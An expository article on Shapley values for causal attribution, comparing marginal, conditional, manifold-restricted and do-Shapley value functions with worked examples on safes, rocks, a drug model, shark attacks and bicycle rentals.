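# Shapley values for causal attribution: interventional and counterfactual value functions

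## Dividing one outcome among several causes

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the parties that produced it together. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in his 1953 doctoral dissertation. It belongs to cooperative game theory, which uses what each group of players could achieve to work out what each player should receive. Economists and political scientists have used it to split a surplus or measure the power of parties in a parliament. More recently, researchers in causal inference and machine learning have replaced the players with causes. They use it for causal attribution, which means working out how much of an outcome each cause accounts for. For example, a company might want to know how much of its loss of customers is due to changes in its discounts and how much to changes in its sales calls, or how much each of several changed inputs contributed to a computer system's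 failure.

An obvious way to measure a cause's effect is the but-for difference, which is the actual outcome minus the outcome had that cause alone been different. Civil courts use a version of this measure. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, describes the rule that a defendant is responsible for an injury if it would more likely than not have been avoided but for the defendant's action.

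The but-for difference works well for a single cause, but with two causes the differences can add up to more or less than the outcome. Suppose a safe opens only when two people both turn their keys, and the outcome is 1 if it opens and 0 if it stays shut. When both turn their keys, each person's but-for difference is 1, because the safe would have stayed shut without that person. The differences add up to 2, twice the outcome to be divided. In a group of n people who are all necessary, they add up to n. In their course slides *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use this case to explain why a group cannot simply pay every member their marginal contribution, which is what the group would lose without that member.

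Suppose Billy and Suzy each throw a rock at a window. The rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have broken the glass. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Bernstein uses the rocks as the paradigm case in *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell us About Overdetermination*. The window would have broken even if only one of them had thrown, so both but-for differences are 0 and neither gets any credit. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) give a similar example in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, where rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass and stopping either one alone leaves it wet. Bernstein notes a possible reply, that a single rock would have broken the window with slightly less force, so the two rocks jointly produced the actual shattering. That reply depends on describing the outcome very finely. If the outcome is only whether the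 window broke, both differences are still 0.

In both examples, the but-for difference measures each cause's effect only when every other cause is present. The Shapley value also counts its effect when some or all of the others are absent. The calculation starts with every cause at its baseline, the value that replaces its actual value in the comparison (here, no key turned or no rock thrown). It then switches the causes to their actual values one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the outcome, and averages these credits over all possible orders. At the safe, the first key changes nothing and the second changes the outcome from 0 to 1. Each person comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. At the window, the first rock changes the outcome from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing, so each thrower also gets 1/2.

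The shares are now 1/2 and 1/2 in both cases, so they add up to 1, but they don't show whether both causes were needed or either alone would have been enough. The but-for differences do distinguish the two cases, despite their faults.

### The formula and its axioms

To state the rule in general, let N = {1, …, n} be the set of causes, which are called players. A coalition is any subset S of N. The value function assigns each coalition a number v(S), with v(∅) = 0. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined v(S) as the amount that a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. Causes do not bargain, so here v(S) is roughly how much of the outcome the causes in S bring about while the rest stay at their baseline.

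The share of player i is then its average contribution over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

The sum runs over the n! orders π, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who come before i in the order π. Only the membership of that set matters, not its internal order, so one can group the terms. If the players in S come before i, they can line up in |S|! ways, and the players after i can line up in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Multiplying these two numbers, dividing by n! and simplifying gives the subset form:

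$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The sum runs over the coalitions that leave i out, and the binomial coefficient in the denominator is the number of them that have size |S|. The weight on a coalition S equals 1 divided by the product of n and this number. The Shapley value is therefore i's average contribution over all coalitions of one size, averaged again over the sizes 0 to n − 1. With three players, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two single-player coalitions has weight 1/6, and the pair has weight 1/3.

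Shapley did not start from the averaging. He started from properties that a fair division should have and proved that exactly one rule has them all. In the modern list, which Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives, there are four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), the whole amount.
- Symmetry: two players who contribute the same to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: a player who contributes nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
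- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

The but-for difference satisfies all of these axioms except efficiency, which it failed above. Shapley himself had three axioms, and according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, the first covered both efficiency and null player. The word "efficiency" is a little misleading, as Serrano points out, because its economic sense fits only when separate coalitions never lose by joining. The two rocks break that condition, since each is worth 1 alone and they are worth 1 together. For causes, efficiency means only that the shares must add up to the difference being explained.

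The axioms leave only one rule because every value function is a sum of simple games whose shares they fix. In each simple game, a coalition is worth c, which may be negative, if it contains every member of some set R, and 0 otherwise. Players outside R are null and get nothing, while those inside are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets c divided by the size of R. Additivity then fixes every share in the original game. The window example is the game "Billy's rock" plus the game "Suzy's rock" minus the game "both rocks", so Billy's share is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, as before.

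That argument relies heavily on additivity, which Serrano regards as the axiom with the least moral content, a property that mainly keeps the calculation simple. H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that additivity isn't needed. His theorem keeps efficiency and symmetry but replaces additivity and the null player axiom with marginality, which requires that a player who makes the same contributions to coalitions in two games get the same share in both. The Shapley value is again the only rule that qualifies. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, a working paper by Young from 1982, states the condition as strong monotonicity, meaning that a player whose contributions all rise or stay level must not end up with less. The null player axiom follows from Young's axioms. In a game where every coalition is worth 0, efficiency and symmetry give everyone 0. A null player in any other game also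 contributes nothing to any coalition, so by marginality that player gets 0 too.

For causal attribution, Young's version seems more persuasive because it makes a cause's share depend only on the differences that the cause makes. Neyman (1989) proved in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms need not be imposed on every game, only on the subgames of the game at hand and on sums and differences of those subgames. But each of these theorems takes the value function v as given, so the axioms can determine a division among causes only after v has been chosen.

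### A crash with three inputs

Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022), in *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, wanted to explain sudden changes in the metrics of an online advertising system, and they introduce the problem with a toy example. A system crashes when its load reaches 0.9, and

load = 0.5·X1 + 0.4·X2 + 0.9·X3,

where each input is either 0 or 1. At an earlier time all three inputs were 0 and the system was running. Now all three are 1 and it has crashed. How much of the crash belongs to each input?

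The but-for difference can't divide the crash among the three causes, because it is 0 for each of them. The load is now 1.8. Without X1 it would be 1.3, without X2 1.4, and without X3 0.9, which is still just enough for a crash.

For the Shapley value, let v(S) be 1 if the system crashes when the inputs in S are at 1 and the others are at their baseline of 0, and 0 if it keeps running. X1 alone gives a load of 0.5 and X2 alone gives 0.4, so each is worth 0 on its own. X3 alone is worth 1, and so is every coalition of two or three inputs. Sharma and colleagues don't compute the shares for this example, but it is quick to do by listing the six possible orders of the inputs.

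| Order of switching on | Load after each step | Input that triggers the crash |
|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 0.5, 0.9, 1.8 | X2 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 0.5, 1.4, 1.8 | X3 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0.4, 0.9, 1.8 | X1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0.4, 1.3, 1.8 | X3 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0.9, 1.4, 1.8 | X3 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0.9, 1.3, 1.8 | X3 |

X1 triggers the crash in one of the six orders, X2 in one and X3 in four, so their shares are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which add up to 1. The subset form gives the same shares. For example, X1 contributes only to the coalition {X2}, which has weight 1/6.

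Sharma and colleagues define their version in the opposite direction, starting from the crash and setting inputs back to 0. The result is the same, because each order of switching inputs off reverses an order of switching them on, and the same input changes the outcome in both.

X1 and X2 get equal shares although their coefficients differ. With a threshold, an input's share depends on when it can change the outcome, and in this system X1 and X2 can do so in exactly matching circumstances. Serrano gives a more extreme example of a parliament with 100 seats, where 51 make a majority. Two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5, and three hold one seat each. The party with 5 seats gets 1/3, the same as each 46-seat party, because any two of these three parties have a majority and none has one alone. The single-seat parties get nothing.

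The shares also depend on which other inputs changed. If X2 had stayed at 0 while X1 and X3 rose to 1, X1 could not have brought the load to 0.9 without X3, so X3 would get full credit for the crash. The shares also depend on how inputs are grouped into players. If X1 and X2 are treated as a single input, the example has the same structure as the two rocks, and the merged input gets 1/2, whereas X1 and X2 get 1/3 in total when counted separately.

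Listing every order is impractical for larger problems. Twenty causes form more than a million coalitions, and each needs its own v(S). For their advertising system, Sharma and colleagues approximate the average by sampling 1,000 coalitions.

### Structural causal models and counterfactuals

The crash was easy to analyze because the equations were known and no input influenced another. Real causes often affect each other, and much of what determines an outcome goes unrecorded. A structural causal model is the usual tool for describing such a situation precisely. It has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term represents all other influences on the variable that the model leaves out. A probability distribution over the noise terms completes the model.

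*Counterfactuals*, a set of lecture slides, has a small example about a student called Joe. X is the encouragement he gets, H is his homework and Y is his exam score:

X = U_X
H = 0.5·X + U_H
Y = 0.7·X + 0.4·H + U_Y

The three U's are the noise terms. Their values determine everything else through the equations, so fixing all three specifies an individual case, which here is one student in one year.

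An intervention, written with the do-operator as do(H = 2), replaces the equation for H with H = 2. Encouragement then no longer affects homework, though it still affects the score directly. Selecting the students whose homework happens to be 2 is different, because those students tend to have had more encouragement, which raises their scores directly.

Suppose Joe had X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5. Calculating what he would have scored with twice the homework takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

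1. Infer the noise from what happened. U_X is 0.5, U_H is 1 − 0.5·0.5 = 0.75, and U_Y is 1.5 − 0.7·0.5 − 0.4·1 = 0.75.
2. Change the cause: replace the equation for H by H = 2.
3. Recompute with the same noise. Y = 0.7·0.5 + 0.4·2 + 0.75 = 1.90.

Joe would have gained 0.4. Holding the noise fixed makes this an answer about Joe rather than about students in general, but it requires knowing the actual equations. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, stress that a diagram of which variable causes which, together with the full joint distribution of the data, does not determine such statements. Different equations can fit both and still imply different counterfactual outcomes for Joe.

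The evidence often does not determine the noise terms exactly. Step 1 then gives a probability distribution over them, and step 3 gives an average over that distribution. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes that skipping the action step gives an ordinary conditional probability, while skipping the abduction step gives the effect of an intervention on the whole population.

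Pearl's hierarchy has three levels: observation, intervention and counterfactual. In Pearl's examples, a shop's records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but not what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because past price rises may have happened in quite different circumstances. An experiment can answer the question about prices, but it can't show whether aspirin stopped one person's headache, because nobody can rerun the same afternoon without the aspirin.

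*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) works through a model in which one drug looks very different at each of the hierarchy's three levels. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of the resistant patients, 95 per cent have high blood pressure, and none of the non-resistant patients do. Doctors prescribe the drug to 90 per cent of patients with high blood pressure and to 10 per cent of the others. With the drug, resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, resistant patients survive with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.3.

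| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What share of patients survive among those who took the drug, and among those who did not? | 0.74 and 0.32 |
| Intervention | What share would survive if everyone had to take it, and if nobody could? | 0.25 and 0.40 |
| Counterfactual | Of the patients who went without it and died, what share would it have saved? | 0.02 |

The drug looks excellent in the records because doctors mostly give it to people with high blood pressure, who are all resistant. If everyone took it, only the resistant quarter would survive, compared with a survival rate of 0.25·0.7 + 0.75·0.3 = 0.40 if no one did. The counterfactual answer needs the abduction step. The drug would have saved a patient who died without it only if that patient was resistant. Resistant people make up 25 per cent of the population but only about 2 per cent of those who died untreated,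 because dying untreated is evidence against resistance.

Information from a higher level of the causal hierarchy answers questions at the lower levels, but Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level leave the answers at higher levels undetermined. Answering those higher-level questions requires additional assumptions about the causal structure.

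All of this affects the Shapley formula through v(S), the one term that the formula does not define. Choosing v(S) took little thought in the crash example, but it takes more in the drug example. For the coalition that contains only the drug, v(S) could be the expected survival of patients who are observed to take the drug, which is 0.74, well above the population average of 0.44. It could also be the expected survival if everyone had to take the drug, which is 0.25, well below that average. A third option is to pick a patient who took the drug and lived, and subtract from that outcome the same patient's expected survival without the drug. Every such patient is resistant and would have survived untreated with probability 0.7, so the drug's contribution is 0.3 on average, which is positive even though the drug kills more people than it saves.

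Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) show in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* that several rival attribution methods are the Shapley formula with different value functions. The methods all average over orders in the same way and differ only in the number they assign to a coalition.

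## Conditional and marginal value functions for explaining a model's output

The best-known of these methods divide a machine learning model's prediction among its inputs. A bank's model might take 28 figures about a customer's accounts and return the probability that the customer will default on a mortgage. The inputs are the players, and their shares add up to the prediction for this customer minus the average prediction for all customers.

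Other researchers had already explained predictions with Shapley values when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named their version SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and released software for it. They showed that six existing methods all represent a prediction as a sum of contributions from the inputs, and that only the Shapley value does so while meeting a few conditions close to Young's axioms.

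The formula requires a value v(S) for each coalition S, which should be the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in S. But most models cannot run with inputs missing. A model that computes 2·income − debt has no output without both numbers, and entering 0 for a missing debt means that the customer owes nothing. Some earlier methods train a separate model for every coalition, but 28 inputs form about 268 million coalitions, and the bank uses only one of those models. SHAP therefore keeps the original model, fills in the missing inputs with values from the data, and averages the resulting predictions. The average depends on which distribution those values come from.

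### Two ways to fill in the missing inputs

Let f be the model, x the case to explain, and X a case drawn at random from the population. Write x_S for the inputs in S and X_rest for the others. The conditional Shapley value uses

$$v(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S],$$

which is the average prediction for cases that have the same values as x on the inputs in S. The marginal Shapley value uses

$$v(S)=E[f(x_S,X_{\text{rest}})],$$

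where the missing inputs come from their overall distribution, whatever the values in x_S. To estimate it, one keeps the customer's own values for S, copies the rest from a random row of the training data, runs the model, and averages over many rows. The copied inputs keep their usual relationship to one another, but not to the inputs in S.

With either definition, v(∅) is the average prediction and v(N) is the prediction being explained. The average prediction is rarely 0, but this doesn't affect the shares, because the Shapley formula uses only differences between coalitions' values.

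If the inputs are independent, knowing x_S does not change the distribution of the other inputs, so the two definitions give the same value. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the model f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, whose inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. When these inputs are independent, both definitions give Shapley values of 1, 2 and 3 for the input (1, 1, 1).

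Suppose that x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.8. The marginal shares stay the same, but the conditional shares change. Observing x2 = 1 raises the expected value of x3 to 0.8, so x2 alone is worth 2 + 3·0.8 = 4.4. Similarly, x3 alone is worth 4.6, and the two together are worth 5. The share of x2 is the average of 4.4 and 5 − 4.6, which is 2.4, and x3 gets 2.6. The correlation moves credit from x3, which has the larger coefficient, to x2.

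Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value but estimated it with the marginal one, assuming independence to make the calculation easier. Other researchers then disagreed about whether the definition or the calculation needed correcting.

### Shark attacks and ice cream

Lee and colleagues give an example in which the two definitions disagree about whether an input matters at all. A team of analysts wants to explain why profit was high in a month when shark attacks and ice-cream sales were also high. One hidden factor, which could be hot weather, makes attacks and sales both high in half of all months and both low in the other half. Profit is high exactly when sales are high, and shark attacks have no effect on either. With 1 for high and 0 for low, the coalitions have these values:

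| Known inputs | Conditional v(S) | Marginal v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shark attacks | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ice-cream sales | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the second row. Ice-cream sales are always high in months with many shark attacks, so the conditional value is 1. Intervening to set shark attacks to high would leave sales unchanged, high half the time, so the interventional value is 1/2. With the conditional values, shark attacks therefore get a share of ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4, the same as ice-cream sales. With the interventional values, shark attacks get 0 and ice-cream sales get the full 1/2.

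The conditional result doesn't violate the null player axiom, because shark attacks are evidence about sales and so contribute to the conditional v. But a reader of the explanation probably expects the stronger guarantee that an input the model never uses gets a share of zero. Of the two, only the marginal value provides this guarantee.

### Why the marginal value is an intervention

The example builds on *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), which defends the marginal value on causal grounds. They distinguish a fact about the world, such as a customer's real income, from the number entered in the model's income field. The number is normally a copy of the real income, but an analyst can enter a different number without changing the customer's real income or anything related to it.

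Entering a number is therefore an intervention, do(x_S), on the model's inputs. The other fields still hold copies of facts about a randomly drawn customer, so they keep their overall distribution, and the expected output after the intervention equals the marginal value, E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The only causal assumption here is that a model's inputs cause its output, so we don't need a causal diagram of customers' lives.

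If this is right, Lundberg and Lee calculated SHAP values correctly despite defining them wrongly, and estimating the conditional value more accurately makes SHAP worse. Janzing and colleagues note that SHAP's developers had meanwhile changed its method for tree-based models in line with this view.

### Combinations that never occur

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, had proposed such an improvement. They argue that inputs in real data are rarely independent and that the marginal calculation can be badly wrong when they are dependent. They estimate the conditional distributions in several ways, for example by giving more weight to training cases that resemble x on the inputs in S. In simulations with three normally distributed inputs and a linear model, all their methods outperformed the original calculation once the correlation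 between inputs exceeded 0.05.

But Aas and colleagues measured accuracy as distance from the conditional Shapley values, which they took to be the true ones. Their simulations show that the marginal value is a poor estimate of the conditional value, which Janzing and colleagues would not dispute. The mortgage example from Aas and colleagues shows that the choice between the two can reverse the direction of a contribution. For one customer, a group of related inputs raised the predicted risk of default more than any other group under their conditional method, but lowered it more than any other under the original marginal method.

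A more direct objection to the marginal value is that it combines one customer's values with another's, which can produce a combination that no real customer has. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that training does not control a model's output for such cases, and they describe the result as garbage in, garbage out. The "data manifold" is the region of possible inputs where real cases lie.

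They tested the objection on artificial data where the correct explanation was known. Each case had 20 numbers. In 99 per cent of cases, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. The other 1 per cent were outliers, in which the first five numbers were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, so the first five numbers should have had the five largest shares. The marginal shares failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at low noise and two-thirds at the highest noise, while the conditional shares failed far less often. Mixing numbers from a "0" case and a "1" case creates new outliers, so the marginal calculation included artificial outliers in its averages.

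The same weakness lets a developer conceal what a model does. Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data, but the share that the marginal value function assigned to sex fell to zero. One could reply that zero is correct if the new model uses other inputs that predict sex instead of using sex directly.

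That reply doesn't work for the models in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* by Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), which follow an earlier attack by Slack and colleagues. One model classified criminal defendants by race alone when the inputs looked realistic, and by two made-up columns otherwise. The marginal calculation ranked a made-up column first for more defendants than it ranked race first, although the model used only race for realistic cases. The conditional calculation made the same mistake, but because it gave the made-up columns credit for their correlation with race, which Taufiq and colleagues had built in.

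### True to the model or true to the data

The conditional value uses the model's output only for realistic cases, so two models that agree on all such cases get the same conditional shares. Frye and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it can also hide a difference between models. Lee and colleagues trained one classifier on coloured digits whose hue was strongly correlated with the digit, and another on greyscale versions of the same images. The conditional shares were identical for the two classifiers, although the second could not use hue. Intervening on hue gave hue a share of zero for the greyscale classifier and a positive share for the other. This difference would matter for digits in unfamiliar colours.

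Chen and colleagues, two of whom introduced SHAP, argue that the choice of value function depends on the purpose of the explanation. They recommend the marginal value function for explanations that are "true to the model" and the conditional one for explanations that are "true to the data".

Chen and colleagues considered loan applicants who want to know what they would have to change to lower their predicted risk of default. They trained a model to predict default and ranked each applicant's inputs by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. They then replaced the inputs with their averages one at a time, from the top of each ranking. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. For a linear model this is almost guaranteed, because an input's marginal Shapley value equals its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is how much the model's score falls when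 the average replaces the input. The result confirms that marginal Shapley values describe the model, but it cannot show that an applicant who made these changes would be any more likely to repay.

The second example aims to find genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, chose 40 at random, and simulated a response that depended only on those 40. They then fitted a model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional share recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal share, because the dropped genes still got credit. Part of this advantage came from the choice of model, since the marginal shares also spread the credit when they used a model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes.

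Frye and colleagues tested more directly what conditional shares measure by predicting whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs, training a separate model for each of the 1,024 coalitions. The average gain in accuracy from adding an input closely matched its conditional share in the single original model. A conditional share thus measures how much information an input provides about the outcome. This can be useful for detecting bias, since a sensitive input that a developer left out of a model still gets a share if other inputs carry the same information. But a share can be true to the data without being causal, as when shark attacks provide perfect information about ice-cream profits but do not cause them.

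The conditional value is also harder to estimate because it needs a conditional distribution for every coalition. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls it the standard choice in the field but notes that these distributions are usually unknown. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) provides confidence intervals for conditional shares averaged over a population, and its authors believe no earlier method did so.

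### Attempts at a compromise

Blöbaum and Minorics, two of the three researchers who had defended the marginal value, later accepted part of the objection. With Taufiq, they proposed ManifoldShap, which keeps the intervention but discards unrealistic cases:

$$v(S)=E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z].$$

Here Z is a region that contains most of the real data, such as all points where the data density exceeds some threshold. In the test with criminal defendants, this method ranked race first for most of them and never ranked a made-up column first.

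The restriction gives some credit to unused inputs again. Taufiq and colleagues tested a function that used only one of two inputs, which had a correlation of 0.85. The unused input got the larger share of the credit in 4 per cent of cases with ManifoldShap, in none with the unrestricted intervention, and in more than 30 per cent with the conditional value. When they altered the function outside the region holding 99.9 per cent of the data, the figure rose to about 10 per cent for ManifoldShap and to more than 50 per cent for the unrestricted intervention.

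A larger region brings the shares closer to those of the unrestricted intervention, while a smaller one protects better against manipulation. No compromise is possible when features are perfectly correlated. In the shark example, the only realistic combinations are high attacks with high sales and low attacks with low sales. If Z contains just these two, setting attacks to high leaves only cases with high sales, so v for shark attacks is 1 again and their share returns to 1/4.

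Yeh and colleagues instead multiply the model's output by the density of the data, so that unrealistic cases count for little. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product rather than the model. If f = exp(x1²/2) and the two inputs are independent standard normal variables, the product does not depend on x1, so x1 gets a share of zero even though it is the only input the model uses.

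*RelShap* (2026) makes a narrower change, for cases where one input determines another. Its example is the model αX1 + βX2, where X1 determines X2. When X1 is known, the method sets X2 to the value X1 determines. When only X2 is known, it draws X1 from its overall distribution. Compared with the marginal value, this moves half of X2's share to X1, even if α is 0 and the model does not use X1. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits each share into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between the inputs.

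### What "interventional" means

Much of the literature calls the marginal Shapley value "interventional", including Chen and colleagues and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023). The word is also in the name of the SHAP library's fast algorithm for decision trees, which Laberge and Pequignot (2022) analyse in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*. The term fits the argument of Janzing and colleagues, but the intervention changes the numbers that enter the model, not what those numbers describe in the world.

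Other authors use "interventional" for interventions on the world. The documentation of shapr, an R package, lists marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values separately, and only the causal ones use an "interventional" distribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that authors should report which value function they used, since the shares have no meaning without it.

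*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the marginal value counts only an input's direct effect on the model's output. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from the season and the temperature but uses only the temperature. On two days at 13 degrees Celsius, one in autumn and one in winter, the marginal shares are identical and the season's share is zero. But 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn, and the marginal shares omit the season's effect on rentals through the temperature.

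The conditional value does give the season a share, but it also gives one to shark attacks, in both cases because the two inputs are correlated. Crediting the season but not shark attacks requires a v(S) that represents what would happen if someone set the variables in the world itself, as in the do-Shapley value.

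## Setting causes in the world: the do-Shapley value

The do-Shapley value uses

$$v(S)=E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)],$$

which is the average outcome Y if someone set the variables in S to their observed values for the whole population. The variables outside S respond to this intervention. If a variable in S affects one outside it, that effect happens as usual and carries through to Y. The marginal value omits such effects. The conditional value includes them, but it also counts what the variables in S reveal about their own causes.

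When S is empty, v(S) is the ordinary average of Y, so the shares add up to E[Y | do(x)] − E[Y].

In the drug example of Bareinboim and colleagues, resistant patients tend to have high blood pressure, and doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure. For a patient who had high blood pressure and took the drug, these two facts are the players.

| Coalition | Conditional v(S) | v(S) with the do-operator |
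|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| High blood pressure | 0.97 | 0.265 |
| Drug | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.25 |

Everyone observed with high blood pressure is resistant, and 97 per cent of them survive. But raising everyone's blood pressure would not make anyone resistant. It would only lead doctors to prescribe the drug to 90 per cent of the population, and the survival rate would be 0.9·0.25 + 0.1·0.40 = 0.265. If everyone takes the drug, blood pressure has no effect on survival.

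The conditional shares are 0.39 for blood pressure and 0.17 for the drug, while the do-Shapley values are −0.09 and −0.10. Blood pressure gets its negative do-Shapley value entirely through its effect on prescriptions. These values are averages for the population, but every patient who had high blood pressure and took the drug survived. Counterfactual value functions address this mismatch.

### Explaining a model's prediction

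Heskes and colleagues proposed this value function for predictions, with a model's output f(X) in place of Y, and called the results causal Shapley values. To put numbers on their bicycle rental example, suppose the temperature averages 15 degrees over the year, 5 in winter and 17 in autumn. The model predicts 100 more rentals for each extra degree and doesn't use the season. On a 13-degree day in either season, it therefore predicts 200 fewer rentals than its yearly average.

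For the winter day, setting only the season lowers the expected prediction by 1,000, because winter days are on average 10 degrees colder than the year as a whole. Setting only the temperature lowers it by 200, and so does setting both. The season contributes −1,000 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its share is the average, −500. The temperature contributes −200 if it comes first and +800 if it comes second, so its share is +300.

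| Day at 13 degrees | Marginal shares | Causal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | season 0, temperature −200 | season −500, temperature +300 |
| Autumn | season 0, temperature −200 | season +100, temperature −300 |

The season loses half its effect because half the orders fix the temperature first. A variant that allows only orders that put causes before their effects gives the season the full −1,000. Heskes and colleagues think this variant may suit a clear sequence of events, but they show that it is unstable. For example, a model might predict 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs, each 0 or 1, is 1. When it does, each input normally gets 1/4. Declaring that one input precedes the other changes the shares to 0 and 1/2, even if neither affects the other.

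Causal Shapley values also separate each contribution into a direct and an indirect part. When input i joins coalition S, its contribution is

$$\underbrace{E[f(x_S,x_i,X_{\text{rest}})\mid do(x_S)]-E[f(X)\mid do(x_S)]}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{E[f(X)\mid do(x_S,x_i)]-E[f(x_S,x_i,X_{\text{rest}})\mid do(x_S)]}_{\text{indirect}}$$

The direct part is the change in the prediction when x_i replaces the random value of input i and the remaining inputs keep their earlier distribution. The indirect part is the further change when the remaining inputs respond to x_i. Averaging each part over all orders of the inputs gives the direct and indirect parts of the share. In the bicycle example, the season's share is entirely indirect and the temperature's is entirely direct.

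These shares depend on causal knowledge that the data cannot supply. Heskes and colleagues consider a model f = βx2, which does not use its other input, x1. Both inputs have mean 0, and the expected value of x2 given x1 is αx1. Four different causal structures can produce the same data:

| Relation between the inputs | Marginal share of x1 | Conditional share of x1 | Causal share of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
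| x1 affects x2 | 0 | ½αβx1 | ½αβx1 |
| x2 affects x1 | 0 | ½αβx1 | 0 |
| A hidden factor affects both | 0 | ½αβx1 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | ½αβx1 | ½αβx1 |

The marginal and conditional columns are the same in every row. Only the causal shares distinguish an input like the season from one like shark attacks.

A user rarely knows the full causal structure, so Heskes and colleagues let the user supply a partial one. The user sorts the inputs into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states for each group whether its members are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another. For data on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., Heskes and colleagues put the long-term trend first, then the season, then all the weather variables. The season got much more credit for high summer rentals and low winter rentals in the causal shares than in the marginal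 ones.

As with the marginal and conditional values, whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose of the explanation. The season's share would mislead an auditor checking which inputs the model uses, but would help someone who wants to know how conditions in the world led to the prediction.

### From a model to an outcome in nature

A model can be run on any combination of inputs. Jung and colleagues extended the method to real-world outcomes, for which this is impossible. In their example, a company wants to know how nine variables, including sales calls, discounts and reported bugs, contribute to keeping its customers. It has records of past customers but cannot observe what one of them would have done after fewer sales calls. Do-Shapley values use the same formula as causal Shapley values, and the two coincide if Y is the output of a model.

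They justify the do-Shapley value with four axioms, stated for an outcome whose average is 0:

- Perfect assignment: the shares add up to E[Y | do(x)].
- Causal irrelevance: a variable gets 0 if setting it never changes the distribution of Y, whichever other variables someone has also set.
- Causal symmetry: two variables get equal shares if setting one always has the same effect on the distribution of Y as setting the other, whichever of the remaining variables someone has also set.
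- Causal approximation: for every coalition S, the sum of its members' shares is close to E[Y | do(x_S)]. More exactly, the shares minimise a weighted sum of the squared differences over all coalitions, for some positive weights.

The do-Shapley value is provably the only one that satisfies all four properties. Causal approximation makes each share a linear function of the coalitions' values, as additivity did in Shapley's proof, because the solution of a least-squares problem is linear in those values. Causal irrelevance then makes each share a weighted sum of the variable's own contributions. Causal symmetry makes the weights depend only on the size of the coalition, and perfect assignment fixes them at the weights in Shapley's formula.

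Jung and colleagues stress that their axioms, unlike Shapley's, do not assume a given value function. But two of the axioms already require the shares to match the average effect of an intervention, so the theorem cannot show that this effect is the right quantity to divide.

### Which effects the data can determine

To calculate do-Shapley values from records, one needs E[Y | do(x_S)] for every coalition, and each of these must be identifiable, meaning that the data and the causal graph determine it. The drug example has this graph:

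blood pressure → drug → survival

blood pressure ← resistance (unrecorded) → survival

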